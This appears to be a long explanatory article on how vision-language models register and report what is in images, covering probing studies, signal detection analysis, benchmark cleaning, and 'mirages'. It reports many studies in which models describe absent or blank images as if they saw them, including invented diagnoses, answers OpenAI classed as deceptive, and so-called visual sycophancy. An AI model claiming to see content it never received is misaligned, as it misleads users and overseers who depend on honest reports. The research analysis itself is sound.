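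If the model mentions the extra shape with probability at most θ on each run, the test's acceptance rates can differ by at most Kθ over K runs. For example, if the model mentions the shape once in a thousand runs, the difference over 20 runs is at most two percentage points.

The proof's relevance depends almost entirely on whether such pairs of situations can occur. Assuming that different models make independent errors would rule out many of these pairs, but models often share errors. Internal states can help where outputs can't, because a probe may find traces of a shape that never appears in the text.

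Disagreement between answers can still help flag errors. In tests where models had to click on the right part of a screen, a second model disagreed with 61% of GPT-6.1's wrong answers. A second run of GPT-6.1 disagreed with only 17% of them, because the model tended to repeat its mistakes. The second model also disagreed with more of GPT-6.1's correct answers than the second run did.

### Counts inside open models

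With open models, researchers can look for the total inside the model. El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, showed four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters pictures of one to nine objects. They trained probes on the last token of the prompt to predict the true count, the count the model would state, and whether that stated count would be wrong. Most types of probe for the true count had F1 scores above 0.8, where 1 is perfect. The smallest model, InternVL2-1B, stated the right count for only 24% to 30% of the synthetic pictures.

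The true count became readable at earlier layers than the stated count. El-Shangiti and colleagues then measured how much the probes for the true count and the probes for the stated count read the same directions in the model's vectors, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same directions). Nonlinear probes scored near 0, and linear probes scored higher but well below 1. The researchers conclude that the models often encode the right count along directions that have little connection with the number they state. The linear probes are the better evidence here, because two nonlinear probes can have very different weights even when they read the same information.

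To test for a causal effect, the researchers pushed InternVL2-1B's internal state away from the direction for the number it had stated and towards the direction for the true number. On one set of pictures, this raised accuracy from about 27% to 46%, while pushes in random directions didn't help. This shows that pushing along these directions can change the answer. But the researchers used the true count to choose where to push, so the test doesn't show that the count the model had registered was controlling its answer. Pushing towards a wrong number might have made the model state that number just as effectively.

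They also used the probes to decide when to tell a model that its answer was "definitely wrong" and ask again. This raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points on average. But telling the model it was wrong about every picture did slightly better in 7 of the 20 combinations of model and picture set, so some of the gain probably came from having a second try.

In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to count characters in text up to 99, but to count black stones in pictures of Go boards only up to 49. The model counted perfectly within both training ranges but got every board with 50 or more stones wrong. Its answers for these boards clustered at 49 and at small numbers such as 5 and 6.

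The model's visual tokens did register the individual stones. A linear probe, trained only on boards with up to 49 stones, classified whether each visual token contained a black stone. Adding up its predictions gave the right total on boards with as many as 120. On boards within the trained range, hiding the tokens of a few stones lowered the model's stated count by exactly that many. Pang and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen3-VL-32B, a much larger open model. On small boards, its accuracy collapsed above five stones, but the summed probe predictions were off by less than 0.1 on average.

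They conclude that the models have the quantity but can't turn it into a number word. The summed verdicts support this only weakly because, as with a list counted by code, the adding takes place outside the model. Stronger support comes from a comparison task in which the small model had to say whether a board and a string of characters held the same number. Between 50 and 99, it was right more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. To do that, it must have some state that depends on the total. The failure then resembles the one that Gideoni and colleagues produced by leaving pizzas out of the training data.

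### Evidence and criterion

Unlike a count, a yes-or-no answer can be wrong in only two ways, which makes it easier to separate poor evidence from a readiness to say yes. Signal detection theory does this with two numbers, and *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains the method for language models.

Suppose the question is "Is there a traffic light in the picture?" The theory assumes that each picture produces some amount of evidence, x, on a single scale. The values of x form one bell curve for pictures with a traffic light and another, centred lower, for pictures without one, and the two curves overlap. The model answers "yes" whenever x exceeds a threshold. The sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the centres. If c is negative, the model is biased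 towards "yes".

Researchers estimate both from the hit rate H (how often the model says "yes" when the object is there) and the false-alarm rate F (how often it says "yes" when it isn't):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z turns a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve that has this proportion below it. With 80% hits and 30% false alarms, z(0.80) ≈ 0.842 and z(0.30) ≈ −0.524. So d′ ≈ 1.37 and c ≈ −0.16, a slight leaning towards "yes".

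Now keep d′ at 1.37 and move only the criterion. If half the pictures contain a traffic light, the results are:

| Criterion | Hits | False alarms | "Yes" answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.00 | 95% | 62% | 79% | 66% |
| −0.16 | 80% | 30% | 55% | 75% |
| +0.50 | 57% | 12% | 35% | 73% |

The evidence is the same in every row. If the curve for pictures without a light is centred at 0, the threshold is about 0.52 when c is −0.16 and about 1.18 when c is +0.50. A picture whose evidence is 0.9 therefore gets "yes" with the first threshold and "no" with the second, even though the model registered the same evidence both times.

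Accuracy alone can't reveal such a shift, and can even rise because of it. If 90% of the pictures contained a traffic light, moving the criterion from −0.16 to −1.00 would raise accuracy from 79% to about 90%. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) makes this point about models that judge building damage from photographs, where a test with many badly damaged buildings favours a model that flags everything.

The theory fits language models only approximately. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested text models on classifying passages as AI-written or not. When the prompt gave the share of AI texts as 80% instead of 20%, the criterion moved by 1.19 on average and d′ by 0.14, although d′ should not have moved on a strict reading of the theory.

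"Evidence" here also means whatever drives the answer, which may include a language prior as well as visual information. So d′ computed from answers describes the whole path from picture to answer. In the earlier example, the state matched the light's colour 95% of the time and the report matched it 75% of the time, so d′ falls from 3.29 for the state to 1.35 for the report. Changing the criterion could not restore the lost information. A report can therefore fail to track registered information because the information was lost on the way to the answer, or because the model's criterion for saying "yes" is too high or too low.

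### Yes-or-no questions about objects

POPE, the benchmark Zhang used for patching, asks about equal numbers of present and absent objects. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) explains that the absent objects come in three versions: objects picked at random, objects common in photographs, and objects that usually accompany what is in the picture, such as skis in a snowboarding scene.

*RelCheck* (2026) reports that the original LLaVA answered "yes" to 76%, 80% and 86% of the questions in these three versions, although "yes" was right only half the time. In the version with skis, its hit rate of 98% implies a false-alarm rate of about 74%, which gives a d′ of about 1.46 and a criterion of about −1.37. The model's answers depended on the object's presence about as much as in the worked example, but the model needed very little evidence to answer "yes".

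*Machine Psychometrics* (2026) suggests classifying hallucinations as failures of sensitivity or of criterion. This distinction helps in judging repairs. *CAST* (2026), for example, uses captions to steer a model's attention. On questions about common objects, it reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's false alarms from 274 to 120 out of 1,500, and its hits from 1,360 to 1,277. By these figures, d′ rose from 2.23 to 2.45 and the criterion went from −0.21 to +0.18. The method improved the model's discrimination somewhat, but its larger effect was to shift the model from a slight leaning towards "yes" to a slight leaning towards "no".

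Training can push a model the other way, towards answering "yes". *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) describes training the same LLaVA model on wrong answers that closely resemble right ones. On the version of POPE with accompanying objects, hits rose by 13.9 percentage points but overall accuracy fell by 4.8. The reported rates imply that the criterion moved from about +0.27 to −0.41 and that d′ fell from 1.88 to 1.60. Training on the right answers alone produced most of the shift towards "yes".

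Before any repair or training, the same model leaned towards "yes" in one study and "no" in the other. The choice of absent objects doesn't explain this, since objects that often accompany those in the image usually cause more false alarms than objects that are merely common. The studies may have used different prompts or different ways of extracting an answer. Some researchers search the model's text for "yes", while others compare the probabilities of particular tokens. The criterion depends on the prompt and scoring method as well as the model, so a single figure for LLaVA's bias means little.

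### When familiar facts override the picture

The altered chessboards that Trott describes come from a larger experiment. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, used an image generator to create pictures of 91 well-known animals with one extra leg, then asked the same five models how many legs each animal had. The models answered correctly for 1.01% of the three-legged birds and 2.50% of the five-legged mammals. They made no mistakes with the original versions of the animals, logos, flags and boards in the study.

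The models' wrong answers were rarely random. About 76% of all answers matched the familiar fact, such as two legs for a bird, whereas a model that couldn't count would produce a spread of numbers. Changing the resolution made little difference. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, and printing the subject's name on the picture lowered it by 2 to 6 points. Accuracy rose with longer reasoning to a peak of about 40%, then fell as the reasoning grew longer still.

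An expectation that overrides part of a picture can come from the rest of the picture, even when the subject is unfamiliar. Vo and colleagues also drew new grids in which the number of marks per cell followed a regular pattern, except in one cell. When asked about that cell, the models often gave the number that would have fit the pattern.

Underspecified questions can also produce wrong answers, and *HumanSightBench* (2026) found in its pilot work that they caused many apparent failures of perception. They don't explain the familiar-count errors well, because people scored near the ceiling on *CounterCount* (2026), which pairs ordinary and altered pictures of the same subjects. The 16 models it tested averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, and most of their wrong answers were the usual count for the subject.

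In signal detection terms, a hit is giving the usual number for an ordinary picture, and a false alarm is giving that number for an altered one. The hit rate is 91.6% and the false-alarm rate is at most 50.5%, so d′ is at least 1.37. If all the errors gave the usual number, the criterion is about −0.7. Pooling 16 models is crude, and some may have ignored the alterations completely, but on the whole the extra leg did affect the answers. The models needed much more evidence to give an unusual number than a usual one.

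In everyday use, that leaning is reasonable. For an ideal observer who wants as few errors as possible, the criterion should satisfy

c × d′ = ln [P(altered) / P(ordinary)].

If one dog picture in a thousand shows five legs and d′ is 1.37, then c should be about −5, and the observer should answer "four" almost every time. With evidence this weak, a model is right to rely on its prior. But this doesn't explain why the evidence that reaches the answer is so weak when people can see the fifth leg plainly. Zhou and colleagues' patches on the three-legged ostrich raised the same question.

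*CounterCount* attributes the errors to evidence that the models have but underuse. Four changes made the models rely more on the picture: warning them that counts might be unusual, breaking up the visual context, letting them reason, and redirecting their attention to the parts they had to count. A warning might only move the criterion, making models more willing to report unusual counts. To show that it improves sensitivity, researchers would also have to check that it doesn't make models report extra legs on ordinary dogs.

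### Right once, wrong the next time

The errors described so far come from crowded scenes, old models or doctored pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google researchers, looks for failures on easy material. Its 544 questions, which most people can answer, come in groups of four close variants and were developed from questions that at least one recent model had got wrong. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants.

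Some drop is expected from arithmetic alone, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. Still, anyone who relies on a model to read thousands of similar images needs the stricter figure.

Questions about visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. This label describes the type of question, so it doesn't show that the errors arose in the encoder. The mug question also requires the model to compare the mugs, keep a tally and state a number.

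The repeated tries are more informative about where errors arise. If a model answers the same question about the same picture correctly once and incorrectly the next time, its visual tokens were practically identical both times, so the difference must come from the words it sampled, including any reasoning it wrote before answering. Unless the correct answer was a lucky guess, the model had registered enough visual information to give it. Variants with different pictures don't support this inference, because the visual tokens differ too.

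Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols. The visual tokens may have lacked the necessary detail, which reasoning cannot restore, or the model may have kept reasoning from its own first description of the mugs without using the picture again. Running the model several times would expose some of these errors, but not the ones it repeats on every run.

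## Statements about images that are missing or blank

If a model describes a photograph that nobody supplied, the description cannot be based on information from that photograph. Leaving out an image is therefore a simple way to test whether a model's claims to see something depend on visual input. Images also go missing by accident, when an upload fails or a program drops an attachment.

### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

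Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, call such a description a mirage. In a mirage, the model makes up the picture itself, whereas in an ordinary hallucination it adds a false detail to a picture it was given. The model's answer in a mirage may still happen to be right.

Asadi and colleagues' test, Phantom-0, has 200 questions about images that aren't there, ten in each of 20 categories such as X-rays, handwriting and floor plans. They sent the questions to models through the developers' APIs, in most cases with nothing added. A reply counted as a mirage if GPT-5 judged that it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any uncertainty. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 all produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average.

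The replies could be very specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas license plate number, "BYR 3342", and a count of exactly 98 people in a crowd. Asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, and each listed structures that supposedly identified the tissue.

Most models' rates rose to between 90% and 100% when Asadi and colleagues added an instruction to base statements on the visual evidence. The companies' chat apps detected missing images more often than the programming interfaces did, but adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" removed that advantage. Both additions imply that there is an image, so whether a model writes "based on the image" seems to depend more on what the text implies than on whether any visual tokens are present.

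Gemini 3 Pro tended to diagnose disease when medical images were missing. Asadi and colleagues asked it for a diagnosis from a missing brain scan, chest X-ray, heart tracing, pathology slide and photograph of a mole, 200 times for each. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, together outnumbered it. The prompt wasn't neutral, since it stated that one image was attached and asked for a final diagnosis.

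Training can greatly reduce mirages. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes rewarding the model for admitting that it could not do a task, such as one with a missing image. When OpenAI then removed the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, it classified 9% of the answers from GPT-5's reasoning version as deceptive, compared with 87% for its predecessor, o3. GPT-5 did much worse on Phantom-0, so this training may not carry over well to other questions, but the two tests also used different criteria.

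*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, 2026) reports similar problems in 14 open models, with mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0%. A detector that uses a separate image encoder to check whether the picture fits the question cut the rate to 7.5%.

### Benchmark scores without the images

Many questions in visual benchmarks can be answered without the picture. Asadi and colleagues tested four leading models on six benchmarks with and without the images. Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average, where a model that fell from 80% to 60% would have kept 75%. Medical benchmarks were near the top of the range.

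This ratio understates how much the models rely on the images, because it doesn't correct for lucky guesses. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans. If a model gets 70% right with the scans, flipping a coin would get about 50% right without them, which is 71% of the model's accuracy.

The paper's figures also vary more than its summary suggests. The paper states that every model's accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. But in its later counts, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 758 of 2,000 questions (37.9%) on the medical benchmark MedXpertQA-MM without images. With images it got 77.8%, so the gain was 39.9 percentage points, slightly more than its accuracy without them.

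Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model, a version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with all the images removed. On held-out questions, the model beat all the leading multimodal models and scored more than 10% above radiologists on average. It also wrote explanations that read like descriptions of real X-rays.

That is strong evidence that many of ReXVQA's answers can be inferred from the questions. It's much weaker evidence about how the other models answered, because they and the radiologists hadn't studied 100,000 questions from the same source. But it shows that a convincing description of an X-ray requires no visual processing.

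A further experiment gave GPT-5.1 questions without their images, using either the same prompt as if the image were there or one that told the model the image had been removed and it should guess. Accuracy was lower with the guessing prompt on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions, accuracy was higher with the ordinary prompt in 23 subjects and with the guessing prompt in five.

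Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model has two modes, and that pretending to have the image lets it exploit patterns it doesn't use when guessing. The result shows that testing a model by telling it to guess underestimates how many questions it can answer without images. But the guessing prompt also asked for a written reason, and either the instruction to guess or the request for a reason could have changed how the model reasoned. The comparison also doesn't show that the model builds up anything like a picture.

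### Removing questions that don't need the image

B-Clean is Asadi and colleagues' method for repairing an existing benchmark. They run each model without images, list the questions it gets right, and delete every question that appears on any model's list. Then they test all the models on the remaining questions with the images restored. (An optional extra step trains a text-only model and removes what it can answer too.)

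| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

Rankings can change because two models may earn their scores on different questions. On the full MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 led Gemini 2.5 Pro by eight points. Judging from the counts, this lead came entirely from questions that at least one model had answered without the image. With images, GPT-5.1 got about 79% of those questions right and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 68%. The two models scored nearly the same on the rest.

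The changes in rank are small, though. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three benchmarks. The other two models swapped places on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM, but by margins of only about five and ten questions, which could easily be due to chance.

Lucky guesses also inflate the number of deleted questions. If three models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on about 58% of the questions (1 − (3/4)³). B-Clean would delete all of these even if every question required its image. So although B-Clean deleted about three-quarters of each benchmark, that doesn't mean that many questions are flawed.

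On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. This can happen because B-Clean keeps only questions the model answered wrongly without the image, so a model that gave the same answers with the image would score zero. The low score therefore suggests that GPT-5.1 often repeated its text-based answer even when given the microscope image. Checking whether its wrong answers were the same in both runs would settle this.

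### Why a correct answer without the image proves little

A model that answers a question correctly without the image may still use the image when it has one. Asked the color of a traffic light, for example, it may answer "red" from its language prior when there is no photograph, and from the lamp's visual tokens when there is one.

Asadi and colleagues say explicitly that they don't claim models never use images, and their results show that at least one model does. GPT-5.1 got 829 MMMU-Pro questions right without images and about 1,315 with them, so it got at least about 486 right only with the image. The comparison doesn't show what its answers depended on for the questions it got right both times.

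Swapping the image is a better test than removing it. If the question stays the same and a green light replaces the red one, a report that tracks the colour will change to "green", regardless of what the model would have guessed without a photograph. The two photographs should otherwise be as similar as possible, as they were with the altered bananas and ostriches.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's grounding as the average change in its answer probabilities when another image replaces the original. Grounding is zero only if the image never affects the answer.

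They used a coarser swap, testing ten open models on 1,000 questions and pairing each question in turn with its own image, an all-black image, a wrong image from the same domain (another chest X-ray, say) and a wrong image from a different domain. The wrong images usually don't show what the question asks about, so a good answer would point this out. Across the three unsuitable images, the models answered as if the image supported the question from 45.0% of the time (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) to 88.2% (Idefics3-8B).

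Qwen2.5-VL-7B did this for 73.9% of the black images, 37.5% of the wrong images from the same domain and 23.7% of the wrong images from another domain. So even this model, which is prone to mirages, responds to what an image contains. A test with only black or missing images would have made it look much less responsive.

The rates are probably too high. Ahmed and colleagues used an AI judge, and people who checked a sample confirmed only about 60% of the mirages it flagged.

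### Why training permits mirages

Ahmed and colleagues argue that the usual training objective gives models little reason to avoid mirages. Training rewards a model for assigning a high probability to the right answer. Compare the best possible model with the best model that ignores images. The difference between their average penalties is

L(ignores images) − L(best) = I(A; V | Q),

the information that the image V carries about the answer A once the question Q is known. If 90% of the traffic lights in the training data are red, ignoring the photographs costs about 0.47 bits per question, compared with 1 bit if red and green are equally common. If the wording gives the answer away, ignoring the photograph costs nothing.

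Ahmed and colleagues also argue that ordinary training data contain no questions with missing or unsuitable images, so training doesn't determine how the model responds to them. They suppose that the model answers as it would for the images that usually accompany that question. People tend to ask about images that show something noteworthy, which would explain why the model favours answers that involve disease. This account of how models generalise is an assumption that they didn't test directly.

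Their training experiments do support the general argument. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different mixtures of examples, changing only the language model:

| Training examples | Mirages, black image | Mirages, wrong image from same domain | Refusals with the right image |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 72.4% | 37.2% | 1.6% |
| Right images only | 100% | 93.6% | 0% |
| Right and black images | 0% | 91.6% | 0% |
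| Right, black and both kinds of wrong image | 0% | 17.0% | 22.2% |

Further training on ordinary questions made the model answer every question about a black image. Adding black images to the training data, paired with the reply that the image is blank, fixed that case but almost no others. The complete training mixture worked much better, but the model then refused to answer more than a fifth of the questions that came with the right image.

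### Three measurements with a black image

A mirage could arise because the blank image leaves no trace in the model, because the trace doesn't affect the answer, or because the model answers anyway. Hong and Quan (2026) try to separate these cases in *To See or To Please*. They asked nine open models 1,000 questions about objects, counts, positions and everyday knowledge, both with the original photograph and with a black image of the same size.

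They begin by asking whether the black image registers. They take a few fixed sentences such as "The image is completely black" and compute the average log-probability per token that the model gives each one. The score is the largest increase in this average when the black image replaces the photograph:

LAD = max over sentences a of [S(a | black, Q) − S(a | photograph, Q)].

LAD stands for "latent anomaly detection". A score of 1.5, the cutoff, means that the black image made each token of the sentence about 4.5 times (e^1.5) as likely on average.

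Next they measure how far the black image shifts the model's output probabilities. For this they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities P with the photograph and those with the black image:

D = Σ_w P(w | photograph, Q) ln [P(w | photograph, Q) / P(w | black, Q)].

The sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. D is zero if the two sets of probabilities are the same. Hong and Quan average D over the 30% of response positions where it is largest, and set the cutoff at 1.

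Suppose the model gives "red" a probability of 90% and "green" 10% when it is shown the photograph. If the black image changes these to 60% and 40%, D is about 0.23. If it changes them to 10% and 90%, D is about 1.76. Hong and Quan call a score below the cutoff a "language shortcut". The first case would count as one, even though the photograph made the model considerably more confident in "red". The share of shortcuts rises from 7.0% with a cutoff of 0.5 to 47.7% with a cutoff of 2.

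If both scores exceed their cutoffs, another language model classifies the response to the black image as a refusal or a definite answer. Hong and Quan call a definite answer in this case "visual sycophancy", though no user pressures the model. The last column below gives all the invented answers, regardless of the first two scores.

| Model | Not registered | Language shortcut | Commits | Refuses | All invented answers |
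|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 98.0% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.0% | 3.4% | 3.9% | 92.7% | 4.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 0.0% | 29.7% | 4.3% | 66.0% | 14.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.0% | 4.7% | 40.1% | 55.2% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.1% | 27.5% | 25.5% | 46.9% | 45.8% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0.0% | 21.2% | 34.3% | 44.5% | 45.8% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 1.6% | 39.8% | 40.2% | 18.4% | 76.6% |
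| Pixtral-12B | 5.3% | 14.8% | 71.8% | 8.1% | 91.0% |
| Molmo2-4B | 42.8% | 25.2% | 31.9% | 0.1% | 99.4% |
| All nine | 5.6% | 18.6% | 28.1% | 47.8% | 46.6% |

The headline figure of 28.1% leaves out many invented answers, because most cases in the first two columns also ended in one. In total, the models committed to an answer about a black image nearly half the time. But some of these answers may have been reasonable, since more than a third of the questions asked whether an object was present, and "No" is a true answer about a black image. The judge counted 99.4% of Molmo2's responses as invented. These must include almost all of Molmo2's answers to the questions about whether an object was present, and some of those answers were probably a plain "No".

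Accuracy with the photographs gives little hint of these differences. Molmo2-4B got 71.3% of the ordinary questions right and Qwen3-VL-32B got 75.8%.

A model that refuses to describe a black image can also fail to notice that a photograph is the wrong one. Qwen3-VL-32B invented answers 1.1% of the time for black images, but when Hong and Quan substituted an unrelated photograph, it asserted objects that weren't in it 14.3% of the time. Molmo2 did so 37.1% of the time. Replacing the black images with random noise lowered Pixtral's rate of invented answers from 91.0% to 52.3% but raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 45.8% to 67.9%.

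### Size, generation and a corrected result

Hong and Quan report that larger models of the same generation commit more often. The rate rose from 25.5% to 40.1% between the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, and from 34.3% to 48.0% between the 11- and 90-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2.

For Qwen, moving to the larger model mostly changed how invented answers were classified. The larger model's outputs depended more on the image, so fewer of its invented answers counted as language shortcuts, but its total rate of invented answers fell from 45.8% to 40.4%. Ahmed and colleagues also found fewer mirages in larger versions of Qwen2.5-VL (45.0% at 7 billion parameters, 38.6% at 32 billion and 28.1% at 72 billion). For Llama, however, the total rose from 45.8% to 76.4%. Hong and Quan ran both of the largest models in a compressed 4-bit form, which may have affected the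 results.

The change from Qwen2.5-VL to Qwen3-VL mattered far more than model size. Hong and Quan suspect that the later stages of training explain the difference, but the two generations also differ in other ways. None of these studies tested a model released since summer 2026, so they don't show how common mirages are in the newest systems.

In earlier versions of their paper, Hong and Quan concluded that 75.9% of cases were visual sycophancy and that models never refused. To decide whether a model had committed to an answer, they compared the probability of its own response to the black image with that of a fixed refusal sentence, and counted the response as a commitment if it was more probable. But a model's own response is almost always more probable than a sentence someone else wrote, even when the response is a refusal. The test counted 6,827 of 6,828 responses as commitments, although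 4,299 of those were refusals.

The corrected paper explains this and withdraws the claims that depended on it. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the share of visual sycophancy fell from 98.9% to 0.9%. The relation with accuracy also reversed, and more accurate models now commit less often.

The mistake may also explain why one of Hong and Quan's attempts to fix the problem failed. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to prefer its responses to photographs over its responses to black images, using cases that the old rule had labelled as sycophancy. The model's rate of invented answers rose from 45.8% to 99.7%. Hong and Quan think the model memorised the preferred text. But if the training cases resembled the test cases, about two-thirds of the responses they trained it to avoid were refusals, so the training would have taught it not to refuse.

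### Whether the models have "split beliefs"

Hong and Quan use the term "split beliefs" for a model that registers a blank image but still answers as if it showed something. Part of their evidence is that a probe on the last text token distinguished black images from photographs with at least 99% accuracy in all nine models, and did so from the first layer in eight of them. Probes trained on random labels did no better than chance.

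This is good evidence that the models register the blankness, and it conflicts with one of Hong and Quan's labels. They describe the 5.6% of cases with low LAD as "perceptual blindness", in which the model can't distinguish a black image from a photograph. Molmo2 accounts for most of these cases, yet the probe distinguished black images from photographs at every layer of Molmo2. A low LAD shows only that the black image did little to make the model say the image was black.

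A model can register that an image is blank without believing that it is, just as a camera's light meter can distinguish a black image from an ordinary one without having beliefs about either. A black image changes every visual token at once, so the probe needs only some trace of that change to reach the last token. The probe's success doesn't show that the model represents the image as missing, or that the trace affects the model's output.

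LAD comes closer because it measures the change in probability of a sentence with the right meaning, but a large increase can still leave that sentence very unlikely. If a six-token sentence has a probability of one in 100 million, a LAD of 1.5 means that it rises to roughly one in 12,000. Pixtral passed this test in about 95% of cases but mentioned that the image was blank in only 2 of its 1,000 responses.

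The other supposed belief, that the image shows a dog or a red light, has even less support. The invented answer may just be the most probable continuation of the question. Hong and Quan now claim only that the models register that the image is missing, and say they haven't shown that the models use this information. I think "registered but not reported" describes the finding better than "split beliefs".

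Still, someone reading the answers would miss this finding. Two people read a sample of responses without knowing the scores. They agreed on 25 of the responses that Hong and Quan classed as sycophantic, and found no sign of the blank image in 20 of them.

An intervention could show whether the model uses the information. Researchers could remove the part of the internal state that the probe reads in black-image runs that end in a refusal and see whether the model starts inventing answers. They could also strengthen that part in runs that end in an invented answer and see whether the model starts refusing. The training experiments by Ahmed and colleagues provide indirect evidence. Changing only the language model eliminated mirages about black images, so the information must already have reached the language model in a usable form.

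### Whether there are two kinds of mirage

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) propose in *Mirage Probes* that mirages come from two processes. In "textual biases", the model answers from the wording without using vision. In "spurious images", it constructs false visual content internally and answers as if it had seen it. If so, cleaning up a benchmark's text would address the first kind of mirage but not the second.

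They looked for signs of mirages in runs where the model had the image. For each question, they compared the model's responses with and without the image. They labelled the response with the image "mirage-like" if both responses gave the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if the model said without the image that it couldn't answer. They discarded most other cases as ambiguous.

These labels depend on the inference that the traffic-light example shows to be invalid. A model that reads the lamp correctly is still labeled "mirage-like" if it would have guessed "red" in similar words without the image. The label mainly reflects whether the model would have admitted that it lacked an image.

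To keep the probe from relying on the topic, Ben-Levi and colleagues had another model paraphrase each question four times. They then paired a paraphrase that produced a mirage-like response with one that didn't, for the same image. On radiology questions from VQA-RAD, linear probes on the main stream of internal states were 75.0% accurate for Ovis2.5-2B and 72.0% for Qwen3-VL-32B, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple classifier given only the words of the responses was about 62% and 59% accurate, respectively.

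The probe's advantage over the word classifier was smaller on the other two benchmarks. For Ovis on MedXpertQA, the probe scored 68.0% and the word classifier 66.7%. Probes given the difference between the model's states with and without the image scored far higher, up to about 97% on the same paired data. But the labels come from comparing the model's behaviour with and without the image, so the input to those probes included much of what determined the label.

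The argument for two kinds rests on VQA-RAD being different. GPT-5 mini judged that about 98% of the VQA-RAD questions with mirage-like responses needed the image, compared with 58% for MMMU-Pro and 50% for MedXpertQA. Ben-Levi and colleagues also measured how much the question's text helps Ovis find the right answer a*:

PHI = log p(a* | question) − log p(a* | "What is the answer?").

The average was 1.20 for MMMU-Pro, meaning that the text typically made the right answer about 3.3 times as likely. It was 0.30 for MedXpertQA and −0.41 for VQA-RAD. Ben-Levi and colleagues reason that if the text of a radiology question doesn't help and the model still answers confidently, it may be relying on an imagined picture.

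A simpler explanation is that the model guesses badly. A question can make the model likely to answer "yes" without making it likely to be right, even if the model hasn't imagined a picture. Responses to VQA-RAD could also be easier to classify because its answers are short free-form or yes-or-no, while the other two benchmarks are multiple choice.

Some of their results count against the proposal. When they trained probes on only the questions that seemed to need the image, accuracy didn't improve, although separating the two kinds should have helped. They also found no sign of mirages in the vision encoder or the projection, so any false visual content would have to arise inside the language model. There it would be hard to distinguish from ordinary knowledge of what X-rays usually show, which is all the text-only model had when it described X-rays convincingly.

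Ben-Levi and colleagues say the distinction is a hypothesis that will require interventions to test. Researchers could train a probe to detect an enlarged heart in real X-rays, then apply it to runs without an image, before the model has written anything. If the model later reported an enlarged heart in the runs where the probe had detected one, and not in the others, that would at least suggest that the finding was fixed before the model began writing. Researchers would then have to change the internal state that the probe measured and check whether the description changed with it. To show that the content was visual, they would also need to find something that a text-only model given the same question lacked.

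## Whether models can tell what they see from what they supply themselves

When a model says "I see a dog", it claims that there is a dog in the picture and implies that it found the dog by looking. Suppose a user uploads a murky photograph of a dog and writes, "Here's Rex at the park. What do you see?" If the model answers "I see a dog" but guessed this from the name Rex, it is right about the picture and wrong about having seen the dog. A reader can't tell from the answer alone whether the model saw the dog or guessed.

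A source report is a model's statement about whether some content came from the image, the text or its own processing. In a mirage there is no image, so any "I see" is false, and a program can catch it by checking for an attachment. False source reports are harder to catch when the model has an image and also draws on other sources.

### How people tell perception from imagination

Psychologists call the ability to tell what one perceived from what one imagined "reality monitoring". The encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring* traces the concept to a 1981 paper by M. K. Johnson and C. L. Raye, who wanted to explain how people distinguish memories of real events from memories of their own thoughts, and why they sometimes confuse them. According to the theory that grew out of this work, people infer a memory's source from what the memory is like, because memories carry no labels stating where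 they came from. *Monitoring what is real* gives the example of someone who remembers hearing a news story but not seeing it, and so attributes it to the radio. Memories of real events tend to contain more sensory detail, while memories of imagined events tend to contain more traces of the thinking that produced them. Because these differences hold only on average, people sometimes infer the wrong source.

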